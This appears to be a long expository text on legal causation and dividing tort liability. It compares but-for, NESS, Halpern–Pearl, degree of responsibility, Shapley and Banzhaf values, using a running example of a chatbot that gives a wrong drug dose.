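Under the but-for test, neither Alice's gender nor her credit counts as a cause of the refusal. If she were a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her anyway, and if her credit were good, it would still have refused her because she was a woman.

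SHAP, a widely used method that explains a model's prediction by using the Shapley value to divide it among the inputs, cannot separate the two either. Only men with good credit get loans, so gender and credit are as interchangeable in the table of outcomes as A and B were. If applicants are evenly divided by gender and by credit, a quarter of them get a loan. Alice's chance is zero, and SHAP divides the gap of 0.25 equally between her gender and her credit, assigning 0.125 to each.

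Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, Alice's gender is the cause of the bank's refusal. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender to male, the bank grants the loan. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes her credit a cause.

Urbaniak and colleagues then add chance to the example, because real institutions don't apply their policies perfectly. The bank now checks 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5 percent of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10 percent of the time. The table gives four measures of how much each fact about Alice mattered to the refusal. The last two are versions of the researchers' own score, *probabilistic causal impact*.

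| Measure | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan if only this fact were different | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP (size of the score) | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal impact, no witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Causal impact, with "failed the check" as a possible witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Only the last measure ranks gender first. The first row shows why the simpler measures go wrong. A man with Alice's bad credit would probably fail the check, so changing only her gender rarely gets her a loan, while changing her credit helps in the 20 percent of cases where the bank checks a woman. SHAP has a further problem with Bob, a man with bad credit whom the bank checked and refused. It gives his gender a score of the same size as Alice's, 0.107, although being a man only got him the check that Alice was denied for being a woman.

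Using a causal model is not enough to avoid these errors. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, calculate Shapley values on a causal model. Their method handles overdetermination, as when rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass and removing either one would leave it wet. But if the method scores only A, B and D, with a missing document as the baseline, it always compares two rows of the harm table. It would therefore give A and B the same score even when the chatbot never opened B's document. To tell A and B apart, a score has to use what happened in between, such as which document the chatbot opened.

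### Grading causes by sampling

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires a search for a witness that works, and the number of possible witness sets doubles with every variable. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average. Their program repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick at random a set of suspected causes that includes the one under study, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
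2. Run the model with the suspects as they actually were, and check that the outcome still occurs.
3. Run it again under the same random conditions with the suspects changed, and check whether the outcome disappears.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score reflects how often a run passes both checks. A fact that mattered under many choices of witnesses scores higher than one that mattered under few.

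The researchers also argue that grading causes is useful in itself. Suppose one person drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. Another drops a match two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. Both dropped matches are actual causes of a fire, but the second depended on a freak event, and the score can give such events less weight. Tort law deals with freak events later, under scope of liability, so a court may not want them to affect its finding on factual cause.

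Grading can give a cause a positive score even when the evidence shows that it never acted. In an old puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveler's water and another, unaware of this, empties the canteen. If an autopsy finds cyanide, the traveler died of the poison. The poisoner then scores 1/3, but the other enemy still scores 5/24, or about 0.21. The researchers defend this by arguing that he is not completely blameless. In a variant, the poison could not have killed the traveler, who died of thirst, but the poisoner still scores 1/8. The researchers concede that this score reflects no responsibility for the death. It arises because the method also averages over imagined worlds in which the second enemy never emptied the canteen.

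Similarly, publisher B could receive a positive score for a document that, according to the log, nobody opened. A court would need a cutoff to clear B, and the U.S. Supreme Court objected in *Burrage* to causation tests that lack one. For the yes-or-no question, an auditor should use the exact definition wherever the model is small enough.

The researchers tested how small that is on copies of another standard puzzle, in which Sally and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Sally's stone breaks it before Billy's can. Each copy adds four variables and requires the program to identify which thrower was responsible. With an hour of computing time, an exact search through all combinations reached its limit at 17 variables, where there were 65,025 pairs of possible causes and witnesses. The sampling method continued to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. Its rate of correct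 answers stayed above 0.85 up to somewhere between 73 and 89 variables, although the paper's overview gives the limit as about 60.

Guessing between two throwers would be right half the time, so a rate of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. The puzzle also suits the method, because the copies do not affect one another and small changes to the set of witnesses rarely matter. Even so, the sizes are relevant to audits. Modelling a chatbot with twenty documents takes about 43 variables, including two per document for whether it is in the collection and whether it is read. This is too many for the exhaustive search but within the range of sampling.

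A bigger limitation is that the method needs a causal model the auditor can trust. If an equation is wrong, the scores will be wrong too. The analyst also chooses which facts can serve as witnesses and how often to use them, and a poor choice can change the ranking. Neither error will be visible in the output. The researchers ran their method on a property-valuation model in commercial use, but nobody knows the right attributions for that model, so the test shows only that the calculation is feasible.

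In the wrong-dose case, the equations for the first step come from the chatbot's code, which determines when it stops reading. It is much harder to write equations for what a language model does with two documents once both are in its input.

### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a simpler way to grade causes. A party's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts one must change before the outcome depends on that party. A party that is not a cause gets 0.

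Halpern illustrates it with an election among eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

In the original wrong-dose case, where the chatbot draws on both documents, the grades are:

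- D: the injury already depends on the switched-off checker, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.
- A: the injury depends on A's document only after one other change, the removal of B's. So k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- B: also 1/2, for the same reason.

When the chatbot stops at the first dose, B is not a cause, so its degree falls to 0 and A's rises to 1. A's degree is 1 because the injury depends on A when we hold fixed the fact that B's document was not read, and holding a fact at its actual value does not count as a change.

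The definition doesn't require these grades to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the harm. In the original case they add up to 2, so applying them to the $600,000 as percentages would charge the three parties a total of $1.2 million. The grades of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, while those of the eleven in the landslide add up to less than 2.

Dividing each degree by the total would give percentages, here 50 for D and 25 for each publisher, but this extra step needs its own justification. If ten publishers had all supplied the same wrong dose, each would have a degree of 1/10 and D would still have a degree of 1. D's share would be 50 percent for any number of publishers, and anyone using the percentages would have to explain why that is fair.

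Some evidence suggests that the grade matches how people think. Urbaniak and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's account predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than competing models did. But they also cite researchers who applied the grade to database queries, found its rankings unintuitive and replaced it.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which also depends on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. All ten have degree of blame 1/10, the average degree of responsibility each could have expected before firing. Halpern notes that what someone should have known may matter more in law. Suppose a careful publisher in A's position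 would have expected one hospital in ten to run without a dose checker, and no other publisher to make the same mistake. A's degree of blame would then be 1/10, although its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1/2. Blame in this sense bears on whether A should answer for the harm.

### NESS and actual causation compared

The NESS test fails on preemption only when applied to the harm table. Richard Wright required that the causal process behind a sufficient set actually took place. B's document and the switched-off checker would have been sufficient for the injury only if the chatbot had read B's document, which it never did.

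Beckers makes this idea precise using a causal model. He calls a set of facts sufficient for an effect if it guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take. A fact directly causes the effect if it belongs to such a set and the set would not be sufficient without it. When two snipers' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same instant, each shot guarantees the death, so each sniper is a cause.

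An indirect cause is connected to its effect by a chain of such steps. A's document guarantees that the chatbot reads it, reading it guarantees a wrong dose in the answer, and a wrong dose with the checker off guarantees the injury. B's document has no such chain to the injury because the chatbot never reads it.

| Test | Chatbot uses both documents | Chatbot stops at A's document |
|---|---|---|
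| But-for | D | D |
| NESS, from the harm table | A, B and D | A, B and D |
| NESS, traced through the steps | A, B and D | A and D |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | D; A and B only as a pair | A and D |
| Degree of responsibility | D 1, A 1/2, B 1/2 | D 1, A 1, B 0 |

If the chatbot used both documents in the original case, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts A as part of a cause but not as a cause. There is no unused route to shut off, and removing A's document changes nothing while B's stays, so only the pair meets the definition. The older version also allows one to set other facts to values they did not have. It counts A and B each as a cause, just as Halpern counts every voter in the 11–0 election. The two versions therefore disagree about overdetermination, the problem that made courts look beyond the but-for test. An auditor who uses the modified version under a rule like section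 27 of the Restatement should report that A is part of a cause, since a bare "no" would suggest that A had nothing to do with the injury.

Beckers prefers a third definition, which adds a counterfactual comparison to NESS. He grants that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition handles most of the known counterexamples to NESS, but argues that it fails on two types of case. Specialists are still revising these definitions, so an opposing expert can find a published objection to whichever one an auditor picks. The objection matters only if the definitions give different results for the case at hand. When the chatbot stops at the first dose, A and D are causes and B is not under both the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the traced NESS test.

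### Formal models of legal cases

Liepiņa and colleagues wrote a program that applies such definitions to legal cases. The user enters the facts and causal rules, and the program checks whether one fact caused another under the NESS test, under the actual-cause definition, or as an "abductive explanation", a smallest set of facts that guarantees the outcome. They used it to analyze six cases chosen for difficulties such as overdetermination, preemption and harm from a failure to act.

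Their rules for the Dlugash case have the same form as the chatbot's equations. Bush kills Geller if he shoots him. Dlugash kills Geller if he shoots him and Bush has not already killed him. If we hold fixed that Dlugash did not kill Geller and remove Bush's shot, Geller lives, so Bush's shot is an actual cause of the death. Dlugash's shots are not an actual cause. A test that only requires a cause to guarantee its effect would wrongly count them as one, because under the rules Dlugash's shooting also guarantees that Geller dies, since either Bush has already killed him or Dlugash will.

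The program can verify that a verdict follows from the rules, but a person has to write the rules. Critics can fairly say that whoever chooses the variables chooses the outcome. If an expert for publisher A leaves readA and readB out of the chatbot's model, the harm depends directly on A, B and D, and B loses its defense. Halpern accepts that something can be a cause in one model and not in another, and considers this a strength. Lawyers would then argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do.

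That answer works well when there is evidence about the disputed variable. A log showing that the chatbot never opened B's document is a strong reason to prefer the model that includes this fact. If the operator kept no such log, B may be unable to prove its defense, so who counts as a cause can depend on record-keeping. The answer is weaker when the chatbot opened both documents and B claims that its text had no influence. Each side can then propose a model that suits it, and Halpern's definition does not determine which is better.

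Even an undisputed causal model establishes only factual cause. *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) builds the later legal steps into a second program. One module finds the factual causes with a version of the NESS test. Another presumes that a factual cause is legally relevant unless an exception defeats the presumption. The paper takes three exceptions from Wright: the wrong left the victim no worse off than they would have been without it, a later event superseded the wrong, or the harm did not result from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. These exceptions can themselves have exceptions. An unusual outcome may excuse a defendant, but not if it happened because the victim had hemophilia, since the law does not excuse wrongdoers on the ground that their victim was unusually vulnerable.

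This order of steps matters if B's unread document was an innocent mistake. That mistake does not stop A's careless document from being a factual cause, but A can still try to use B's document in a "no worse off" defense.

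## The Shapley value as a way to divide liability

Suppose a court has found A, B and D liable for the patient's injury, and the three disagree about how to split the $600,000. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing what a group gains by working together, and it can divide a joint loss in the same way. Ferey and Dehez propose using it for harms with more causes than were needed to produce them. Their salmon pond example has the same harm table as the wrong-dose case, so their result holds for both.

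### Six orders of arrival

The calculation starts with every party at its baseline, introduces their contributions one at a time, and charges each party for the harm its contribution adds. Three parties can contribute in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Party whose arrival brings about the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | D |
| A, D, B | D |
| B, A, D | D |
| B, D, A | D |
| D, A, B | A |
| D, B, A | B |

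D completes the harm in the four of six orders where a wrong dose is already in the collection. A completes it only in the order D, A, B, and B only in the order D, B, A. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so D's share is 2/3 and each publisher's is 1/6. D pays $400,000, and A and B pay $100,000 each. The orders are used only for averaging, so it doesn't matter who actually acted first.

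With more parties it is quicker to count sets than orders, because the harm a party adds depends only on who is already there. For n parties, the Shapley value of party i is

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three parties it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of both others. D adds harm to the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B}, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. A adds harm only to {D}, which gives 1/6.

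The but-for test uses only one of these differences, the one measured when all the other parties are already present. A and B each score zero because adding either one last changes nothing. Ferey and Dehez mainly criticize the test for treating a zero in that one comparison as no contribution at all.

One party's share can depend heavily on another's mistake. If B had never published the wrong dose, A and D would pay $300,000 each, so B's error saves A $200,000 and costs D an extra $100,000. With ten careless publishers, D would pay about $545,000 and each publisher about $5,500. D could complain that its bill has grown although its own conduct is the same. D's share is larger because a proper check by D would have stopped all ten errors, while correcting any one of them would have done little.

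### Four axioms and the law

Many other formulas would split $600,000 three ways. The usual argument for Shapley's is that only it satisfies all four of these conditions, called axioms: efficiency, symmetry, the null-party axiom and additivity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the formula is unique only if all four hold. Dropping symmetry, the null-party axiom or additivity allows other ways of dividing the same total. The argument therefore persuades a court only as far as the law accepts each axiom.

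*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the whole harm. This corresponds to the tort rule that the victim recovers the full loss and, punitive damages aside, no more. But the axiom also divides the entire loss among the listed parties, so if one of four contributors is missing from the list, the other three pay its share.

Under *symmetry*, two parties that add the same harm to every set, as A and B do, pay the same amount. This fits the law as long as nothing else distinguishes them. But if A never checked its figures and B had good reason to trust its source, few courts would want to charge them equally, even though the harm table would be unchanged. Ferey and Dehez accept this limit in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), where they quote the economist H. Peyton Young's warning that symmetry isn't plausible when the parties differ in some other respect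 that matters to the division.

Under the *null-party* axiom, a party owes nothing if it adds no harm to any set of parties. Ferey and Dehez imagine Smith speeding on a distant highway while Able, Baker and Charlie push Paul's car off the mountain. Smith is careless, but he owes nothing for the car. The Restatement's volume on apportionment contains the same principle: "no party should be liable for harm it did not cause". Courts make exceptions when nobody can tell which of several defendants caused the harm. In his introduction to a 2022 reissue of the article, the legal economist Bruno Deffains describes the American practice of dividing liability by market share when several firms made the same harmful product. Some of those firms may pay a victim whom their product never reached.

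*Additivity* is the least intuitive of the four. If a harm consists of two separate harms, each party's share of the total must equal the sum of its shares of the two. Suppose a second patient lost $200,000 through another wrong dose that only A had published. A and D would split that loss equally. D would then owe $500,000 in total, A $200,000 and B $100,000, whether the two cases were tried separately or together. Ferey and Dehez compare this to the Restatement's rule for divisible damages, under which the court divides the loss into its parts, apportions each part and adds up the results.

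The comparison works for losses that can be separated. Mathematically, though, additivity applies to any two tables that can be added, including tables that don't describe any actual injury, and the law does not address those. Young showed that a different condition can replace both additivity and the null-party axiom. Under his *monotonicity*, a party's payment cannot fall if the harm it adds to each set stays the same or grows. This is easier to defend in court because it ties each defendant's payment to the difference that defendant made.

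That leaves symmetry as the axiom the law is most likely to reject, at least for the final bill.

### The link with the NESS test

The parties with a Shapley value above zero are exactly those that pass the NESS test, provided that adding a contribution never reduces the harm. The proof takes three steps:

1. The Shapley value of party i is an average of the differences v(S with i) − v(S) over all sets S without i, and every set has a positive weight.
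2. If adding a contribution never reduces the harm, no difference is negative, so the average is above zero exactly when at least one difference is.
3. When harm either occurs or doesn't, a difference above zero means that S with i is enough for the harm and S without i is not, which is the NESS test.

Halpern objects that the NESS test, as lawyers state it, never defines "sufficient". Here we can define it using the harm table. A set S is sufficient if v(S) = 1, with everyone outside S at the baseline.

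The proviso in step 2 is necessary. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that would have killed the patient and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. If death counts as a loss of 10 and the worsening as a loss of 1, the doctor's error alone would have caused a loss of 10, the nurse's alone a loss of 1, and both together caused a loss of 1. The doctor's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. The nurse's is the average of 1 and −9, which is −4.

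The NESS test gives the opposite result for the setback. The nurse's omission was enough to cause it, and the doctor's prescription wasn't a necessary part of any set of causes, so the nurse is a cause and the doctor isn't. Lando and Schweizer know of no court case like this. But one software fault can hide another, so before relying on the link, an auditor should look for rows in which an extra contribution lowers the harm.

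The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can agree with these two tests. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing systems of several AI agents, proves a result for models in which increasing an input to a step never decreases the step's output. In these models, something is part of a minimal actual cause under the definition exactly when it passes the NESS test. If the chatbot uses both documents, the condition holds, so all three tests pick out A, B and D. The version that stops at the first dose doesn't meet the condition, because opening A's document keeps the chatbot from opening B's.

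Because of this link, an expert who computes exact Shapley values in an audit and a lawyer who applies the NESS test to the same table will agree on who is a cause. Any party with a score above zero counts, which supplies the cutoff that the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Burrage*, found missing from looser tests. But a table with twenty documents is usually too large to compute in full, so auditors sample some of the orders. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, one order in which a party's arrival completes the harm proves that the party passes the test, but finding no such order in a sample of a thousand doesn't prove that it fails.

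The link doesn't justify the size of anyone's share, since a party with a 1/6 share passes the NESS test just as a party with a 2/3 share does. It doesn't help with preemption either, which the harm table can't show. B would owe $100,000 even if the chatbot had never opened B's document.

Baier, Funke and colleagues discuss the same result in the puzzle of the two stone throwers in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). A responsibility score based on the Shapley value gives each thrower 1/2, while the degree of responsibility is 0 for the one whose stone came too late. They see reason to prefer the equal split, because both throwers did the same thing with the same information. That is a good argument about blame, but the second stone broke nothing, and negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused.

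A court could deal with preemption by clearing B first and then dividing the loss between A and D. The auditor would still have to hold fixed the fact that the chatbot never opened B's document, which makes A and D liable for $300,000 each. If B's document instead stays in the collection as background, the chatbot would have opened it in A's absence, so A adds nothing to any set and D pays the full $600,000.

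### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Ferey and Dehez sort cases with several causes by whether each party was necessary, in the but-for sense, and whether it would have been sufficient alone. The table shows three measures applied to their cases.

| Case | Pattern | But-for causes | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | each sufficient, neither necessary | none | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
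| Paul's car | nobody sufficient or necessary | none | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Bridge (6, 3, 3) | the 6 sufficient, nobody necessary | none | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 each |
| Salmon pond; wrong dose (D, A, B) | one necessary, nobody sufficient | the necessary party | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Push and pull | one necessary, two sufficient | the necessary party | 1/3 each | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

On the bridge, the 6-unit weight completes the overload in every order except the two in which it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore 2/3, and that of each 3-unit weight is 1/6.

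The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three weights, because each becomes decisive after one other weight is removed. Baier and colleagues explain that this measure differs from the Shapley value because it depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to make a weight decisive, not on how many different changes would do so. Removing either of the 3s makes the 6 decisive, but only removing the 6 makes a 3 decisive. The Shapley value reflects this difference, which fits the intuition that the person who left the heavier weight contributed more.

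If the three people paid in proportion to the weight they left on the bridge, they would pay 50, 25 and 25 percent. Under the Shapley value, the owner of the 6 would pay about 67 percent, because that weight was more likely to tip the bridge over its limit. A court that divides pollution damages by the amount each firm released is using a different principle from the Shapley value, and the two can produce different shares even when nobody disputes the facts.

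The bridge and the wrong-dose case have the same three Shapley values. The 6-unit weight could have caused the collapse alone but wasn't needed for it, while D was needed for the injury but couldn't have caused it alone. The Shapley value can't show this difference, because one table turns into the other if you read each order backwards, with parties leaving instead of arriving. An auditor who reports a share of 2/3 should add whether the party was necessary, sufficient or neither.

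In the last case, three people apply force to a car that will be destroyed if the net force on it is at least 10 units in either direction. A pushes with 5 units and B with 20, while C pulls the other way with 15. Without A, the net force would be only 5, so A's push decides the outcome. Under the but-for test, only A, the weakest of the three, is responsible. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/3, which spreads responsibility more evenly but includes C, who was pulling against the direction in which the car went.

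### Causation first, then fault

Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, courts should divide damages in two steps. The court first separates the parts of the loss that different groups of defendants caused. It then divides each part that can't be separated further according to the defendants' shares of responsibility, which depend partly on how badly each behaved. Ferey and Dehez argue that a *weighted* Shapley value matches this procedure. Each party gets a weight for its fault, and the parties divide what they caused together in proportion to their weights.

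Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English appeal. Mrs. Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. Her hospital then negligently advised an amputation she didn't need. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sued the hospital trust for a contribution.

The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone was responsible for the fall, but it shared responsibility for the amputation with the trust, because there would have been no amputation without the fall. The court put the trust's share of responsibility for the amputation at 75 percent and the bank's at 25 percent. The bank therefore bore £53,945 + £28,002 = £81,947, and the trust bore £84,006. These are the weighted Shapley values when the bank has a weight of 0.25 and the trust 0.75. With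 equal weights, the trust would have paid £56,004.

Ferey and Dehez prove more generally that, for successive injuries like these, every fair division of damages corresponds to some set of weights, so a court that divides damages fairly reveals how it weighed the defendants' fault. A division is fair in this sense if no group of defendants pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than it added to the harm the others caused.

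The result doesn't extend to overdetermined harm. In the wrong-dose case, neither A nor B added anything to what the other two did. The only division that is fair in this sense makes D pay everything, so the Shapley shares of 2/3 for D and 1/6 each for A and B violate the condition. Ferey and Dehez note that no division satisfies it in the case of the two fires.

Weighting by fault can also give the party more at fault a smaller share. One can compute the weighted value from orders of arrival in which parties with larger weights tend to come later. In *Webb*, whoever comes later completes the extra harm and pays for it, so more fault means a larger share. But when either of two fires is enough, the first to arrive does all the damage. If Rosaria has 75 percent of the fault and Vincenzo 25 percent, the weighted Shapley value charges Rosaria 25 percent and Vincenzo 75. In the wrong-dose case,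 if publisher A is more careless than publisher B and we double A's weight while leaving B's and D's alone, A pays $100,000, B $150,000 and D $350,000.

Ferey and Dehez claim the match with the Restatement only for successive injuries, and they leave overdetermined harm to later work. The Restatement's method is simpler for one indivisible injury with several sufficient causes. The first step has nothing to separate, so the jury's percentages of fault divide the whole sum. An unweighted Shapley value could inform those percentages as evidence of how strong each causal contribution was. But using the fault percentages as weights in the formula could punish the wrong defendant.

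### Incentives to take care

Ferey and Dehez focus mainly on fairness after the harm. Lando and Schweizer ask which causal test gives people the best reasons to be careful beforehand. In their example, two firms can each pollute a river. If one does, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1 and clean production costs each firm 49, so the best outcome is for both to produce cleanly.

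Under the but-for test, a firm that pollutes when the other does too owes only for the harm it added, 100 − 70 = 30, which is less than the 49 it would cost to stay clean. If each firm expects the other to pollute, both will, and the owner of the fish recovers only 60 of the 100 lost.

Economists had long thought that the but-for test caused no such trouble. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that careful behavior by everyone is always stable under the test, because a firm that expects the other to stay clean would owe the full 70 if it polluted. Lando and Schweizer agree with him, but show that careless behavior by everyone can be stable too.

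The Shapley value removes the bad outcome because each firm owes 50, the average of 70 and 30, when both pollute, while staying clean costs 49. The NESS test also works, because it counts both firms as causes of all 100 deaths and the owner can recover the full loss. No matter how the firms split a bill of 100, at least one of them pays 50 or more and would have done better to stay clean. Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that, when injurers act at the same time, no wasteful pattern of carelessness is stable if the careless parties together always pay at least the loss they caused.

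Two publishers supplying a chatbot that never had a dose checker would be in a similar position. If each expects the other to print the wrong dose, the but-for test gives neither a reason to pay for proofreading. Under the Shapley value, each would owe $300,000.

Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test because it handles cases like the doctor and the nurse, grades the contributions and satisfies the axioms. Incentives can't be the reason, since both methods pass the incentive test. The advantage in cases like the doctor and the nurse matters little until such a case reaches a court.

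Their model also has limits that matter for AI. It leaves out chance, and they note that the bad outcome may disappear when accidents are rare and the parties' risks are mostly independent. The parties must have some idea of what the others are doing, but publishers A and B had never heard of each other. The paper doesn't analyze parties who act in sequence, as the companies in an AI supply chain usually do. For successive injuries, Ferey and Dehez note that the best incentives can require the wrongdoers to pay more in total than the victim lost, which the efficiency axiom rules out.

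### Objections to Shapley shares as a measure of blame

Some lawyers would object to fixed shares. Under joint and several liability, A owes the patient $600,000, so a calculation that puts A's part at $100,000 seems to get the law wrong. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, avoid this conflict by using the Shapley value only after the victim has been paid. European Union law lets a customer overcharged by a price-fixing cartel claim the full loss from any member. That member can then recover from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", but the law doesn't specify how to measure that responsibility.

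This answers the objection wherever defendants can claim from one another. In American federal antitrust cases they can't, so the formula has nothing to divide. Under purely several liability, the shares determine what the patient receives, so if B is bankrupt, the patient is left $100,000 short.

Another objection is that a causal share doesn't measure fault. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) responds by using the Shapley value to divide blame instead. It first determines how blameworthy each group is for the outcome, then divides that blame among the group's members. This accounts for fault, but someone has to judge how blameworthy A and B would be as a pair, and rerunning the chatbot can't settle that.

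*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes judging an AI system by the standard it should have met. In the paper's test, a weak neural network read chest X-rays and was supposed to pass uncertain ones to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The stronger network would have avoided 73 of the errors. It would have made another 83 itself, though the weak network never passed those X-rays on. The framework holds the weak network and the designers of its referral rule responsible for both groups. The missed referrals made no difference to the result in the 83 cases, so a negligence claim over them would probably fail for the same reason Laura Doull's family lost in *Doull v. Foster*.

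Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also object, citing Kumar and colleagues, that the Shapley value assigns blame to those who contribute most to a task. The wrong-dose case shows how this can happen. Suppose we add the maker of the language model as a fourth party, M, whose baseline is no model at all. Without a model there is no answer and no injury, so M is as necessary as D. M and D then each bear 5/12 of the liability, and A and B each bear 1/12. M owes $250,000 for supplying a model that worked as it should, and D's bill falls from $400,000 to $250,000.

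The problem is the choice of baseline. If M's baseline is a model that meets M's legal duties, and M's real model already met them, swapping the two changes nothing. M is then a null party and owes nothing, and D again owes $400,000. The objection therefore holds against any audit that measures a party's contribution by removing the party entirely, but it is much weaker against one that replaces only what the party did wrong.

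The last objection concerns rows of the harm table that could never have happened. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. To compute Shapley values, common methods change the third input while keeping the first two, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on combinations that never occur in real data. A firm that expects an audit could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave fairly on the artificial ones that a Shapley-based tool feeds them.

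*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a broader version of this objection. In Shapley's games, any group of players could form, but some sets of inputs should not count when explaining a model. Including them can give a relevant input a score of zero or an irrelevant one a positive score. The paper concludes that explanations based on Shapley values are fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too strong for the chatbot, because an auditor can run all eight rows with ordinary documents and an ordinary checker.

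Legal cases have a similar problem when nobody can rerun the events. A court dividing damages among cartel members needs to know what prices smaller cartels would have charged. Napel and Welter suggest estimating those prices with the market simulations that regulators already use to predict the effects of mergers. For asbestos, Ferey and Dehez suggest models that relate the risk of disease to the length of exposure. An opposing expert could challenge such estimates on many grounds, but the same is true of the estimate of the victim's total loss, which courts already accept.

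People who agree that a row is impossible can still disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose B had copied its wrong dose from A, so that B's error could not have existed without A's. One solution, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is to average only over orders in which A comes before B. D then pays $400,000, A $200,000 and B nothing. Another is to change the table so that B and D together cause no harm without A, and then average over all six orders. B again pays nothing, but A and D pay $300,000 each.

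## The Banzhaf value and the idea of degrees of causation

The Banzhaf value uses the same harm table as the Shapley value, but it averages over sets of parties rather than over the orders in which the parties could arrive. The American lawyer John Banzhaf introduced the value in the 1960s to measure a voter's influence when some votes count for more than others.

For a harm that either occurs or doesn't, a party's Banzhaf value is the chance that it would be a but-for cause if every set of the other parties were equally likely. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the others to decide whether it contributes or stays at its baseline. For n parties, the value of party i is

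β(i) = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [1 / 2^(n − 1)] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum is a chance only if adding a contribution never prevents the harm, which is true of the wrong-dose case. There, D's switch makes the difference when A's document, B's document or both are in the collection. That is three sets in four, so D's value is 3/4. A's document makes the difference only when the checker is off and B's document is missing. That is one set in four, so A's value is 1/4, and B's is the same. As with the Shapley value, the parties with values above zero are exactly those that pass the NESS test.

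### Turning the values into shares

The three values add up to 5/4. If they were applied directly to the $600,000 loss, D would owe $450,000 and each publisher $150,000. The total would be $750,000, which is $150,000 more than the patient lost. Dividing each value by 5/4 gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. D then pays $360,000 and A and B pay $120,000 each, compared with $400,000 and $100,000 each under the Shapley value.

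Rescaling makes the shares add up to the full bill, but that alone doesn't justify them. The 3/4 was the chance that D would tip the outcome. The 3/5 means only that D accounts for three of the five cases in which a party tips the outcome, and it is not the chance of any event.

Rescaling also makes the amount each party owes depend on whether losses are handled separately or together. The second patient lost $200,000 through a wrong dose that only A had published. If the court handles the two patients' losses separately, D owes $460,000 in total, A $220,000 and B $120,000. If an auditor puts both losses into one table and rescales at the end, D owes about $463,200, A $210,500 and B $126,300. B then owes about $6,300 more because of an injury it had nothing to do with. Under the Shapley value, B owes $100,000 either way.

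### Why the two values differ

| Case | Banzhaf values | Total | Rescaled | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires, each sufficient | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three fires, each sufficient | 1/4 each | 3/4 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Paul's car | 1/2 each | 3/2 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Wrong dose (D, A, B) | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

A push on Paul's car makes the difference when exactly one other person is pushing, which happens in two of the four possible combinations of the other people. When each of three fires is sufficient on its own, a fire makes the difference only if neither of the others is burning, which happens in one of the four combinations of the other fires.

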